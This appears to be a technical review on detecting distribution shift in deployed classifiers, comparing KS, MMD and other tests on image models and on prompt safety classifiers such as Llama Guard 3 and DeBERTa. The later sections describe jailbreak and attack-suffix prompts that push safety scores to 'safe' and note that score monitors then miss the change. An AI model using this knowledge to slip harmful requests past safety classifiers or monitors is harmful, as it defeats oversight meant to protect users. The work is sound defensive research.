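The KS test is relatively insensitive to changes in the tails, which is especially relevant to safety classifiers. The random error in a cumulative curve is largest in the middle of the distribution and small near the ends, but the test applies the same threshold everywhere. With a window of 100, the fraction of scores below the reference median has a standard error of 0.05, while the fraction below the 98th percentile has a standard error of 0.014. A gap of 0.08 is therefore 1.6 standard errors at the median and almost six at the 98th percentile, but it is below the threshold of 0.136 in both places.

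The viral jailbreak, which raises the unsafe share from 2% to 10%, produces such a gap. Even if the classifier separates safe and unsafe prompts perfectly, a KS test with a reference of 10,000 and a window of 100 detects the change only a little over 20% of the time. A chi-squared test on the number of flagged prompts, which raises an alarm when the window contains five or more, detects it 98% of the time with about the same false alarm rate, 5%. However, it cannot detect changes that leave prompts on the same side of the classifier's cutoff.

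The Anderson–Darling test takes the squared gap between two cumulative distributions at each point, divides it by the variance expected there, and adds up the results, which gives the tails more weight. In the simulations of *Weighted Extensions of the Kolmogorov-Smirnov, Cramer-von Mises, and Anderson-Darling Tests* (2026), KS was the most powerful of three tests for a difference in the centre of the distribution, with a power of 0.449 against 0.193 for Anderson–Darling at a sample size of 1,000. For a difference in the tail, Anderson–Darling was the most powerful at every sample size. The simulations gave each observation its own weight, which an ordinary monitor doesn't do, so the ranking is more likely to apply to ordinary monitoring than the exact figures are.

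## Measured power: MMD on embeddings against score tests

Which test has more power depends on how far a given change moves the scores and how far it moves the embeddings, so the tests can't be ranked by theory alone. Researchers have measured both tests on small images, ImageNet photographs and safety classifiers. On images, score tests usually detected more changes than MMD on embeddings, except when the window held only a few images of an unfamiliar kind. On safety classifiers, the two tests were run under conditions too different to rank them.

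### Ten simulated changes to small images

Rabanser and colleagues trained an image classifier on each of two datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (photographs). They altered held-out images in ten ways and tested at α = 0.05 whether samples of altered images differed from unaltered ones. Three alterations added noise at different strengths, and three rotated, moved and zoomed the images at different strengths. One made small adversarial changes, one removed images of a single class, and two combined a change of classes with rotating, moving and zooming. Each alteration affected 10%, 50% or all of the relevant images. The three proportions, two datasets and five random splits gave 30 runs for each alteration and sample size.

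They ran KS tests on each number separately, with the Bonferroni correction, and a single MMD permutation test on all of them together. They ran MMD on at most 1,000 images because of its computational demands. The table gives the share of runs in which each test rejected, averaged over all the alterations.

| Numbers under test | Test | 50 images | 100 images | 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
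| The classifier's ten class probabilities | KS | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| The classifier's ten class probabilities | MMD | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| 32 features from an untrained autoencoder | KS | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| 32 features from an untrained autoencoder | MMD | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.61 |

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an input and then reconstructs it. The untrained autoencoder kept its random initial weights, so its 32 features depend on the image but not on anything learned about the classes.

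KS did better on the class probabilities and MMD on the autoencoder features. Rabanser and colleagues also tried raw pixels, principal components, random projections and a trained autoencoder, where the power of the two tests differed by at most 0.08 at 100 images and 0.04 at 1,000.

MMD is weak on class probabilities, probably because they bunch up near 0 and 1. When a confident classifier puts two images in different classes, their probability vectors are about 1.4 apart. About nine in ten pairs are of this kind, so 1.4 is also the median distance, which sets the bandwidth. If a change lowers the typical top probability from 0.9999 to 0.99, each vector moves by about 0.01, which barely changes the kernel values. KS depends only on the order of the values, so the same change can bring its statistic close to 1. MMD on these outputs therefore mostly compares how often the classifier predicts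 each class. Running MMD on the log-odds might recover much of the lost power, but the experiments did not include this.

The difference between the tests is small when each uses its best representation. At 100 images, KS on class probabilities detected 47% of the changes and MMD on autoencoder features detected 43%. The two were within one percentage point of each other at 10 and 20 images, and at 1,000 images KS detected 70% and MMD 61%.

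### Which changes each test detected

The averages hide large differences between alterations. The next table compares the same two pairings.

| Alteration | KS on class probabilities, 100 images | MMD on autoencoder features, 100 images | KS, 1,000 images | MMD, 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong noise | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Medium noise | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| Medium rotation, movement and zoom | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
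| Adversarial changes | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.83 | 0.40 |
| Removal of one class | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

Each detection rate comes from 30 runs and has a standard error of up to 0.09, so only the larger gaps are informative. The adversarial result makes sense because the attack is designed to push each image towards a wrong answer, which changes the classifier's outputs. Strong noise changes every pixel, and with 10 images, MMD on the autoencoder features detected it in 50% of runs, compared with 17% for KS on the class probabilities.

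Removing one class is a pure label shift, and theory predicts the KS results well. If the classifier separates the classes perfectly, removing every image of a class that makes up 10% of the data gives a KS distance of 0.10 on that class's predicted probability. Removing half of them gives 0.047, and removing a tenth gives 0.009. With ten tests and a reference of 10,000 images, the KS threshold is 0.079 for a window of 500 and 0.024 for a window of 10,000. KS should therefore detect one of the three cases at 500 images and two at 10,000. The measured detection rates were 0.33 and 0.70.

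With 100 images, the threshold is 0.174, so the test cannot reliably detect even the complete removal of a class. A safety classifier has the same problem when the share of unsafe prompts rises by a few percentage points.

Neither test had an advantage when only a few images were altered. With 100 images, 10% of them altered, KS detected 25% of the changes and MMD 26%. With all of them altered, the rates were 64% and 53%. The rates at 10% overstate how well the tests detect rare changes, because two of the ten alterations are combined ones that include a large change whatever the stated share. KS detected these two in 93% and 100% of runs with 100 images, so they could account for about 19 of its 25 percentage points, leaving little for changes that are actually rare.

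A chi-squared test on predicted classes detected 0.22 of the changes at 100 images, less than half the rate of KS on the probabilities. At 1,000 images it detected 0.46, compared with 0.70 for KS. An operator who stores only the predicted classes therefore loses a lot of the information in the probabilities. A new classifier trained to tell the two samples apart detected only 0.21 of the changes at 100 images, because half of the data went to training, but it detected 0.67 at 10,000.

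Rabanser and colleagues did not run MMD on the classifier's penultimate layer. Their results show that the choice of representation can change which test performs best, but they don't include a direct comparison between a score test and MMD on embeddings.

### All four combinations on ImageNet

Bar-Shalom and colleagues did make that comparison, on three networks trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes: ResNet50, MobileNetV3-S and ViT-T. They used 49,000 of the 50,000 validation images as the reference. They drew ordinary windows from the remaining 1,000 images, then altered those images and drew changed windows. The 18 changes included adversarial attacks, noise, rotation and zoom at several strengths, and two collections of unusual photographs. They repeated the experiment on 15 random splits.

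Their main measure is the AUROC, the probability that the test gives a changed window a more suspicious score than an ordinary one. A test that guesses at random has an AUROC of 50%. They also report the percentage of changed windows a test misses when the threshold lets 95% of ordinary windows pass. Subtracting that percentage from 100% gives the power at a false alarm rate of 5%, although the threshold is rough because it comes from only 15 splits. The table averages their published figures over the three networks.

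| Combination | AUROC, window 10 | Window 50 | Window 100 | Window 1,000 | Power at window 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS on classifier outputs | 65 | 86 | 90 | 99 | 76% |
| MMD on classifier outputs | 62 | 79 | 78 | 89 | 58% |
| KS on embeddings | 68 | 80 | 76 | 83 | 55% |
| MMD on embeddings | 68 | 80 | 79 | 81 | 59% |

KS on the outputs had the highest power of the four tests at windows of 50 or more images. At 10 images the embedding tests had slightly higher power, but the difference is within the noise. The advantage of KS also depended on the network. At a window of 100, MMD on embeddings had 70% power against 71% for KS on outputs with ResNet50, but 47% against 80% with MobileNetV3-S.

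The embedding tests hardly improved with more data. With ResNet50, the AUROC of MMD on embeddings fell from 87 at a window of 50 to 83 at 1,000. The next table gives ResNet50's AUROCs on three individual distribution changes, which help to explain this.

| Change | Window | KS on outputs | MMD on outputs | KS on embeddings | MMD on embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects outside the 1,000 classes | 10 | 62 | 43 | 85 | 96 |
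| Objects outside the 1,000 classes | 100 | 99 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Weak adversarial attack | 100 | 72 | 41 | 41 | 63 |
| Weak adversarial attack | 1,000 | 100 | 55 | 71 | 70 |
| Slight zoom out | 100 | 71 | 50 | 46 | 37 |
| Slight zoom out | 1,000 | 100 | 53 | 41 | 18 |

MMD on embeddings had a clear advantage on unfamiliar objects, separating almost every changed window from the ordinary ones with only ten images. The network has to assign such objects to a known class, so its outputs can look fairly normal even when its embeddings don't. The advantage disappeared by a window of 50 images, where all four tests had an AUROC of 94 or more.

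The other two changes are mild. The attack lowered ResNet50's accuracy by 5.2 percentage points and the zoom by 1.8. KS on outputs detected both perfectly with 1,000 images. MMD on the same outputs stayed near chance, which fits the explanation that its kernel can't detect small changes in probabilities close to 0 or 1.

The results for embeddings are harder to explain, because any change in the outputs must also be present in the embeddings, yet neither test on embeddings detected the zoom. An AUROC of 18 means that the test usually rated ordinary windows as more suspicious than changed ones. If each figure compares 15 changed windows with 15 ordinary ones, chance would give an average of 50 with a standard error of about 11, so 18 is unlikely to be an accident. Bar-Shalom and colleagues do not discuss this result.

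### Two disadvantages for MMD

The small reference set may have contributed to the poor results. Bar-Shalom and colleagues gave MMD at most 1,000 reference images to limit computation, while the other tests used all 49,000. At a window of 100, the smaller reference raises the variance of the difference between two averages by only about 10%. At a window of 1,000, it almost doubles the variance. But the smaller reference can't be the main cause, because KS on embeddings used the full reference and also failed to detect the zoom.

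The bandwidth could matter more. Their kernel is exp(−d²/c), where d is the distance between two points and c is the median distance. The usual median heuristic sets c to twice the square of the median distance, so a typical pair has a similarity of 0.61 at any scale. With their c, the similarity depends on the scale of the data. A typical pair has a similarity of 0.37 if the median distance is 1, but about 2 × 10⁻⁹ if it is 20.

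Two vectors of class probabilities are never more than about 1.4 apart, so the formula suits them reasonably well. Distances between embeddings with hundreds or thousands of activations are often much larger. If the code follows the published formula, the MMD tests on embeddings may have used a kernel that treats nearly all pairs as completely dissimilar, which makes the MMD estimate noisy. Rabanser and colleagues give an equivalent formula, so their MMD results on raw pixels may have the same problem.

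These experiments therefore support KS on outputs more strongly than they count against MMD on embeddings. A fair test of MMD would base the kernel bandwidth on the squared median distance, or use several bandwidths at once, and would use the same reference for every method.

### A stronger score test

The detector that Bar-Shalom and colleagues propose is itself a score test, and it beat all four combinations at most window sizes. It works as follows:

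1. Compute one confidence score for each reference image, based on the entropy of the network's output.
2. Choose ten confidence thresholds so that known fractions of ordinary images, from 10% upwards, score above them.
3. Use the reference to calculate a lower bound on each of these fractions.
4. For each new window, measure the fraction of images above each threshold, and add up the shortfalls below the bounds.

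A large total means the network is less confident than usual. Averaged over the three networks, the AUROC was 82 at a window of 10 and 94 at a window of 100, compared with 65 and 90 for KS on outputs. The method keeps only ten thresholds and ten bounds from the reference. In a simulation with a million reference images, it took 0.0005 seconds per window, while KS on outputs took 95 seconds. That comparison overstates the time KS needs, because an operator can sort the reference once in advance.

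The detector can't register a change that makes the network more confident, because it counts only shortfalls. Its p-values are also doubtful. With 49,000 reference images, the bound for the 50% threshold is less than one percentage point below the true fraction, but the fraction in a window of 100 varies by about 5 points, so an ordinary window will fall below that bound more than 40% of the time. The detector then runs a t-test that treats the ten comparisons for each image as independent, although they are strongly related. By a rough calculation, the false alarm rate is well above the nominal 5%. The AUROC doesn't reveal this, because it measures how well a detector ranks windows, not whether its threshold is right. An operator could keep the statistic and calibrate the threshold by resampling.

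For a safety classifier, the same method could replace entropy with the probability of "unsafe" and count excesses as well as shortfalls.

### The score test on safety classifiers

Leong tested both detectors on text, in separate experiments on the same four classifiers. DeBERTa and Text-Moderation are small models that Leong fine-tuned to classify prompts. Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma are language models with 8 and 9 billion parameters. The current version of the single-author preprint lists nineteen corrections to the previous one, but the main KS result changed only from 693 to 694 detections.

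Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 prompts of a new kind. The new prompts were paraphrases of harmful requests, harmful requests in Singlish (the mixed English of Singapore), harmful passages inside long texts, real jailbreaks, or harmful requests with an attack suffix. An attack suffix is a string of tokens that an optimiser chose to make a classifier output "safe". With 20 random seeds and windows of 100 and 200, this gave 800 streams.

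The KS monitor raised an alarm in every stream. In 106 cases it gave a false alarm, either before the new prompts arrived or on a matching stream with no change. Leong calls the remaining 694 streams (86.8%) control-validated detections. The other 13% were excluded because of these false alarms, not because the test missed the change.

The mean latency was 39.7 prompts with a window of 100 and 45.6 with a window of 200. The next table gives the mean latency for each classifier and change, averaged over both window sizes.

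| New prompts | DeBERTa | Text-Moderation | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases | 28.4 | 34.6 | 69.6 | 85.6 |
| Singlish | 32.2 | 33.2 | 93.9 | 83.3 |
| Long texts | 24.5 | 29.6 | 47.2 | 43.9 |
| Real jailbreaks | 23.5 | 24.8 | 42.4 | 27.6 |
| Attack suffixes | 36.5 | 25.3 | 27.9 | 27.7 |

Detecting paraphrases and Singlish took more than twice as long with the two language models as with the small classifiers, but detecting attack suffixes took about the same time with both. An operator therefore can't assume that a detection latency measured on one classifier will hold for another.

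Flaws in the test prompts make some of these figures less informative. Leong cut every prompt to 1,000 characters, so for 200 of the 300 long texts the classifier received only the harmless text around the harmful passage, and the alarms on those texts were responses to the harmless part. In the samples Leong reviewed, 14–20% of the paraphrases and 20–30% of the Singlish prompts were refusals by the model that was supposed to write them. Refusals may be easy to distinguish from ordinary prompts for reasons unrelated to the intended change.

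### MMD on safety classifiers

For MMD, Leong used the penultimate-layer embeddings, a window of 100 and a threshold from 1,000 permutations at α = 0.05. Across four classifiers, three kinds of change and ten seeds, the test flagged all 120 changed streams at the first window examined.

In 30 ordinary windows per classifier, the test gave one false alarm for DeBERTa (3.3%), one for Text-Moderation (3.3%), none for ShieldGemma and three for Llama Guard 3 (10%). If the windows are independent, the 95% intervals are 0.6–16.7% for DeBERTa and Text-Moderation, 0–11.4% for ShieldGemma and 3.5–25.6% for Llama Guard 3. All of them include the 5% target, so the differences between classifiers could be chance. Pooling the 120 windows gives a rate of 4.2%, with an interval of 1.8–9.4%.

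MMD's 120 out of 120 and KS's 694 out of 800 don't show that MMD is more powerful, because the two tests saw different windows. Leong gave MMD only windows that began at the change, so all 100 prompts in each were new. The KS window slid through the change one prompt at a time, so it could set off the alarm while it still held old prompts. On average, about 40% of the prompts were new at the alarm with a window of 100, and about 23% with a window of 200.

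MMD's latency of 100 prompts also results from the design, since no earlier window was tested. A sliding MMD monitor might have fired sooner. Squared MMD shrinks with the square of the mixing rate, so to fire at a mixing rate of 40%, the monitor would need a squared MMD of about six times the threshold on a fully changed window. The alarms alone aren't enough to tell whether it was that large.

Leong set the KS threshold to limit false alarms over a whole stream, but the MMD threshold to limit them on a single window. A sliding MMD monitor would need a higher threshold to keep the same false alarm rate over a stream, and would lose some power as a result.

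The task was also easy for both tests. The reference prompts were harmless and most of the new ones were harmful, and the classifiers had been trained to make that distinction. A change from 30% to 70% coding questions, or a few jailbreaks in a window of ordinary prompts, would be harder for either method to detect. Leong therefore describes the benchmark as measuring how well the tests detect a constructed change in scores, not a loss of accuracy.

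### How much the reference size matters

Another of Leong's experiments shows that unequal reference sizes can make the wrong test look better. An earlier version of the preprint reported that a betting test on the scores was better than KS at detecting weak changes, but the KS monitor had a reference of 100 scores, while the betting test used the average of 500. In one case, the share of paraphrased prompts rose to 30% of the traffic over 50 prompts. With 100 reference scores, KS detected this in 4 of 10 streams, while the betting test detected it in all 10.

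When Leong gave KS the same 500 scores, its threshold fell from 0.292 to 0.187. KS then detected the change in all 10 streams, taking 71.5 prompts on average versus 122.6 for the betting test, and Leong withdrew the claim. Across 120 streams with abrupt changes, KS with the larger reference took 27.5 prompts on average and the betting test took 35.7.

A comparison between KS and MMD needs the same care. MMD had the smaller reference set in the ImageNet experiments, but KS would have it in a comparison built on Leong's original KS monitor.

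### Weak changes and attacks on the score

Leong also measured how small a share of changed prompts a score test can detect, in a simulation with 5,000 prompts per stream. The changed scores came from a normal distribution fitted to DeBERTa's scores on paraphrases. The KS monitor needed a share of 20% to detect at least 80% of the changes, and took 365 prompts. At a share of 12%, it detected 55%. The cumulative-sum detector and a moving average that gives recent scores more weight both detected a share of only 4%, after about 930 prompts, though the cumulative-sum detector had unstable false alarm rates on mixed traffic. When a weak change persists, score tests can therefore detect a much smaller share than KS does. There is no matching measurement for MMD.

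The clearest failure of the score test came from successful attacks. Leong selected 22 prompts whose attack suffixes had made DeBERTa classify harmful requests as safe. The suffixes had pushed most of the scores down to about 0.01, within the range of harmless prompts, and the KS monitor on these scores missed the change in 38 of 40 combinations of seed and window size. The suffixes had the opposite effect on Llama Guard 3, which gave most of these prompts high scores, and the monitor on its scores detected the change in 14 of 40 combinations. These results come from repeated sampling of the same 22 prompts, four of which had lost their suffix when Leong cut them to 1,000 characters, so the results illustrate the failure but can't be used to estimate how common it is.

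An embedding test should have its best chance here, because the attacker has optimised the score and not the embedding. Leong did not run MMD on these prompts, but there is some indirect evidence that it might work. In a separate experiment, Leong trained a linear classifier on DeBERTa's embeddings, and it separated prompts with attack suffixes from ordinary prompts almost perfectly. The same method found no such separation between two random halves of the ordinary prompts, so the result is not just an effect of having many dimensions. However, the attack prompts included some that had failed to lower the score, and those are easier to recognise as harmful. Gao and colleagues' earlier success with adversarial images is further indirect evidence.

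### The comparison an operator can run

The most useful experiment for the running example would slide both tests over the same partly changed windows of prompts, and the operator can run it on stored data:

1. Set aside a reference of ordinary prompts, and use the same one for both tests.
2. Build windows in which 5%, 10%, 20% or 40% of the prompts come from a change that matters, such as a new language, a known jailbreak or a different mixture of topics.
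3. Calibrate both tests to the same false alarm rate over a whole stream of ordinary prompts.
4. Count how often each test fires on the mixed windows.

With 400 windows per setting, drawn from a large enough pool of prompts, the standard error of each measured power is at most 2.5 percentage points. Attacks that succeeded against the classifier are worth measuring in a separate setting, because a score test can fail on them completely.

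The next table lists the main comparisons. "Outputs" means the class probabilities of an image classifier or the probability of "unsafe", and AUROC is in percent.

| Conditions | Window | MMD | KS | Better test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST and CIFAR-10, both tests on outputs | 100 | Detected 0.35 | Detected 0.47 | KS |
| MNIST and CIFAR-10, both tests on untrained autoencoder features | 100 | Detected 0.43 | Detected 0.33 | MMD |
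| MNIST and CIFAR-10, best representation for each test | 100 | Detected 0.43 | Detected 0.47 | KS, narrowly |
| ImageNet, all changes, MMD on embeddings and KS on outputs | 100 | AUROC 79 | AUROC 90 | KS, but MMD's bandwidth is doubtful |
| ImageNet, unfamiliar objects, MMD on embeddings and KS on outputs | 10 | AUROC 96 | AUROC 62 | MMD |
| ImageNet, slight zoom, MMD on embeddings and KS on outputs | 1,000 | AUROC 18 | AUROC 100 | KS |
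| Safety classifiers, harmless prompts followed by mostly harmful ones | 100 | Fired on 120 of 120 fully changed windows | Fired after about 40 new prompts on average | Not comparable |
| DeBERTa, attacks that had already fooled it | 100 and 200 | Not tested | Missed 38 of 40 | Unknown |

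## What an alarm does not say: which inputs, and whether the model got worse

The p-value behind an alarm describes the whole window, so it doesn't show which prompts the operator should read or how many of them the classifier now gets wrong. The operator can rank the prompts using similarities the monitor has already computed, but measuring errors requires labels or an assumption that substitutes for them.

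### Ranking the inputs with the witness function

The witness function is a prompt's average similarity to the reference minus its average similarity to the window. A negative value means that prompts like this one have become more common. The biased squared MMD equals the average witness value over the reference minus the average over the window, so the window prompts with the lowest values contributed most to the alarm. After an alarm, the operator reads the window's prompts in order, starting with the lowest value.

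In the hand example, with reference {0, 1, 2, 3} and window {4, 5, 6, 7}, the witness values at the window points are −0.25, −0.55, −0.58 and −0.44. The lowest value is at 6, which has close neighbours on both sides, rather than at 7, which is furthest from the reference. Ranking inputs by witness value therefore puts those that have become common ahead of those that are most unusual.

This suits a change in the mixture of topics. In the earlier example, coding questions rise from 30% to 70% of traffic. If the average similarity is 0.6 between prompts of the same kind and 0.5 between prompts of different kinds, coding questions get a witness value of about −0.04 and other prompts about +0.04. A single bizarre prompt with a similarity of 0.3 to everything else gets about −0.007 in a window of 100, almost all of it from its similarity to itself, so it ranks behind every coding question.

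Other tests offer similar rankings. Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier to tell window from reference and listed the images it most confidently assigned to the window. They also looked for images whose removal would raise the p-value most, but found the results unremarkable. Kübler and colleagues removed zeros from one sample of handwritten digits, then interpreted their test by sorting images by the output of their trained model, which serves as the witness function. *Partial Wasserstein and Maximum Mean Discrepancy distances* (2021) suggests using the witness function with MMD, but notes that a Wasserstein distance, which measures how far points must move to turn one sample into the other, gives more precise information because it matches individual points.

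Every window has a lowest-ranked prompt, even if traffic hasn't changed. The operator can compare the list with those from a few ordinary windows to avoid overinterpreting it.

### Why MMD needs more than one input

The unbiased estimate is undefined for a window of one prompt, because the window contains no pairs to average. The biased estimate is defined, but it reduces to a constant minus twice the prompt's average similarity to the reference. A permutation test on it compares the prompt with each reference prompt in turn, and raises an alarm only if the new prompt is less similar to the rest than about 95% of the reference prompts are.

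When the change is in the mixture, a better statistic would not solve the problem. In the coding example, a coding question is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33, times as likely under the new traffic as under the old. At a 5% false alarm rate, any test on a single prompt therefore has power of at most 2.33 × 5%, or about 12%.

The test's power rises quickly with the number of inputs if they all come from the changed distribution. Guille-Escuret and colleagues ran MMD on self-supervised features of ImageNet-O, a set of photographs chosen to be hard to recognise as outside ImageNet's classes. The test ranked a batch of three such images above an ordinary batch 64% of the time. The figure was 87% for batches of ten and 98% for batches of twenty. The researchers considered it unrealistic to expect several inputs from the same unusual source in practice, and designed a detector for single images.

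### CADet's score for one image

CADet makes a small sample out of one image by altering it at random:

1. Make 50 randomly cropped and flipped copies of the image and compute their features with the self-supervised network.
2. Average the similarity between these copies.
3. Average their similarity to altered copies of 300 held-out ordinary images.
4. Add the two averages, after scaling the second so that both vary equally across another 2,000 ordinary images.
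5. Flag the image if its score is lower than nearly all of those 2,000 images' scores.

MMD subtracts the similarity between samples from the similarity within them, whereas CADet adds the two. Both similarities tend to be lower for an unfamiliar image, because the network matches the image's copies to each other less well and places them further from ordinary images.

The table gives the AUROC in percent for CADet on two kinds of features. The last column gives the best result among the other detectors compared.

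| Unusual images | CADet, self-supervised | CADet, trained on labels | Best other detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants outside the labelled classes | 83.4 | 95.3 | 90.5 |
| ImageNet-O | 82.3 | 70.7 | 81.2 |
| Adversarial images, average of three attacks | 96.1 | 76.6 | 92.9 |

The result on attacks is the most impressive, because the best competing detector had seen adversarial images during tuning and CADet had not. However, the attacks were designed to fool a classifier, not CADet. If the scores are roughly normal with equal spread, an AUROC of 82 means that a threshold that flags 5% of ordinary images catches only a little over a third of the unusual ones. Guille-Escuret and colleagues call the performance of their network, a ResNet50, insufficient for real-world use.

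### Neural Mean Discrepancy

Dong, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Mean Discrepancy for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, used the functions a trained network already contains instead of searching for the best witness function. For each channel in each layer, they subtracted the average activation on the training data from the average activation on the new inputs. The list of these differences is the Neural Mean Discrepancy (NMD), and its squared length is the squared MMD for a linear kernel on the channel averages. Many networks store the training averages in batch normalisation layers, so the method may not need another pass over the training data.

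Each channel responds to many patches of an image, so even one image provides a small sample to average over. With batches of four and no further training, the average size of the differences separated house numbers from CIFAR-10 photographs with an AUROC of 99.9%. This comparison is easy, and the first five layers were enough for it.

For single images, Dong and colleagues trained a small classifier on the NMD lists of ordinary and unusual images. It reached an AUROC of 95.4% on the harder task of separating CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, which contains photographs of other everyday objects. With the same type of network, a classifier trained with CIFAR-100 as the unusual data reached an AUROC between 98.5% and 99.2% on four other collections. If no unusual images are available, the method needs substitutes, which Dong and colleagues made by scrambling the pixels of ordinary images.

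These results date from 2021 and 2022 and provide little evidence about text. Detectors that score each input from a frozen network's outputs, features or gradients are still used as baselines. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 baselines of this general type with a detector designed to detect lost accuracy, on classifiers for tabular data. The new detector matched or beat the baselines on harmful changes and did much better on harmless ones. Whether an input is unfamiliar is a different question from whether the model misclassifies it, and the same distinction matters for tests on whole windows.

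### Changes that do no harm

With enough data, a test detects any difference its kernel is sensitive to, however small. For example, if the reference sample is very large, a one-sided test on the mean of one feature has 80% power to detect a shift of 0.25 standard deviations with a window of 100 prompts, and a shift of 0.025 standard deviations with a window of 10,000. A busy service that uses larger windows to gain power will also detect more changes that need no action.

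Rabanser and colleagues detected a difference between the MNIST training and test sets, which researchers usually treat as random draws from one source. Many of the most anomalous images were sixes, which lean slightly to the right in the training set and are more open and centred in the test set. A KS test on the sixes gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, far below the Bonferroni-corrected threshold of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵. Rabanser and colleagues nevertheless judged the shift harmless, based on their check of the classifier's accuracy.

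The other example uses COIL-100, which contains photographs of 100 objects from all sides. The reference showed the objects at angles from 0° to 175°, and the window showed them at angles from 180° to 355°. The tests clearly detected the difference, and correctly found none when the angles were shuffled, but the classifier remained as accurate as before. MMD can also detect the shift to CIFAR-10.1, on which classifiers do lose accuracy. A small p-value can therefore occur whether or not the classifier has become less accurate.

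### Harm that leaves the embeddings unchanged

The opposite error arises when only the relation between prompt and label changes, as in the earlier lock-picking example. Suppose 2% of prompts are unsafe and the safety classifier flags 90% of them. A new policy then makes lock-picking prompts, another 3% of traffic, unsafe too, but the classifier flags only 5% of those, the same rate as for safe prompts. Its detection rate falls from 90% to (0.90 × 2 + 0.05 × 3) / 5 = 39%.

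If the relation between input and label changes but the distribution of inputs doesn't, the embeddings have the same distribution as before, so the monitor can't detect the change with any amount of data. *What Changed?*, a 2026 paper on drift detection, uses the standard terms "real" drift for a change in the relation between input and label and "virtual" drift for a change in only the inputs. It also describes WATCH, a monitor that tells the two apart by tracking how badly each example fits the model's predictions. Scores of that kind normally require the true label.

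### Detectron: testing whether the training data still settle the answer

Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, look for changes in the inputs that could make a classifier unreliable. Their idea is that training data settle the right answer for some inputs and leave it open for others. If a copy of the classifier can keep its accuracy on ordinary data while contradicting the original on the new inputs, the training data don't settle the answers there. Their test, Detectron, works as follows:

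1. Train a copy of the classifier further, rewarding it for correct answers on the original training data and for answers on the window that differ from the original classifier's. The reward for disagreeing has a weight of 1/(w + 1), so disagreeing on the whole window is worth less than one more correct training example.
2. Stop training if the copy's performance on held-out ordinary data drops by more than 5%.
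3. Set aside the window inputs on which the copy disagrees, and train another copy on the rest. Train at most five copies.
4. Compute the fraction of the window on which at least one copy disagreed.
5. Repeat the procedure on 100 samples of unseen ordinary inputs, each as large as the window. This can happen before deployment.
6. Raise an alarm if the window's fraction is above the 95th percentile of those 100.

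A variant averages the predictions of the original and its copies, computes the entropy for each input, and uses a KS test to compare the entropies. Ginsberg and colleagues recommend it for its statistical power, but the disagreement rate is easier to interpret because it tracks the share of inputs the classifier gets wrong.

The table gives the power at α = 0.05 over 100 windows. The changes are from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1, from tissue scans at some hospitals to scans at others, and between heart-disease records from different health systems.

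| Test | CIFAR-10.1, 10 inputs | CIFAR-10.1, 50 | Tissue scans, 10 | Tissue scans, 50 | Heart records, 10 | Heart records, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS on classifier outputs | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.46 |
| MMD with a deep kernel | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| Detectron, disagreement | 0.37 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.24 | 0.82 |
| Detectron, entropy | 0.35 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 1.00 |

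Detectron's advantage with ten inputs is large, but the MMD baseline looks faulty. MMD's power on CIFAR-10.1 falls from 0.24 to 0.05 as the window grows, and a sound test shouldn't lose power with more data. The models also differed on the heart records, where Detectron used boosted decision trees while MMD and KS used a small neural network.

A more important limitation is that all three changes lowered accuracy substantially, so the table shows that Detectron detects harmful changes but not how often it raises an alarm on harmless ones. As with MMD, the 5% false alarm rate applies only to windows from unchanged traffic.

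Detectron also needs the original training data and several rounds of training for each window. That would take a lot of compute for a safety classifier with 8 billion parameters, although an operator could try training only a new final layer on the stored embeddings.

### Linking a shift to lost accuracy without labels

Later work tries to avoid the retraining. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, train the classifier with a final layer that gives a probability distribution over outputs instead of one fixed output. Their detector, D3M, draws many alternative sets of predictions for the window, finds the set that disagrees most with the classifier's usual answers, and compares that set's disagreement rate with the rates on held-out ordinary samples. The monitor needs no training data after deployment.

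They prove that, under assumptions about the shift and the true labels, D3M detects harmful changes and resists flagging harmless ones. They also report low false alarm rates and competitive power in experiments that include hospital records. The assumptions matter for a safety classifier. If an attack makes the classifier confidently answer "safe", the alternative predictions will probably agree with it, keeping the disagreement rate low.

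*When to Trust a PFN* adapts the idea to models that classify table rows using labelled examples given as input, without retraining for the task. Its detector, CALD, briefly trains the model's output stage to classify a small labelled set of ordinary rows correctly and to contradict the model's own predictions on the new batch. These goals conflict less on a shifted batch than on an ordinary one, so the error on the labelled rows is lower, and an unusually low error triggers the alarm.

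The evidence for CALD is broader than for Detectron, because its 14 datasets include harmless changes. But the proof that the error falls covers only very severe shifts, and its condition failed on all ten benchmarks where Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues estimated it. The mechanism behind the proof did appear in nine of the ten. For their main results, they chose the learning rate using data known to be shifted, so the false alarm guarantee does not cover those results.

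Another approach changes the null hypothesis. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026), the null hypothesis is that the model's expected loss has not risen excessively, so an alarm on a harmless shift is a false alarm, and the test must control the rate of such alarms. According to *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026), Amoukou and colleagues (2024) estimate the loss with a separate model that predicts the classifier's errors. This test is unreliable if the error model is inaccurate, which may happen on unfamiliar prompts.

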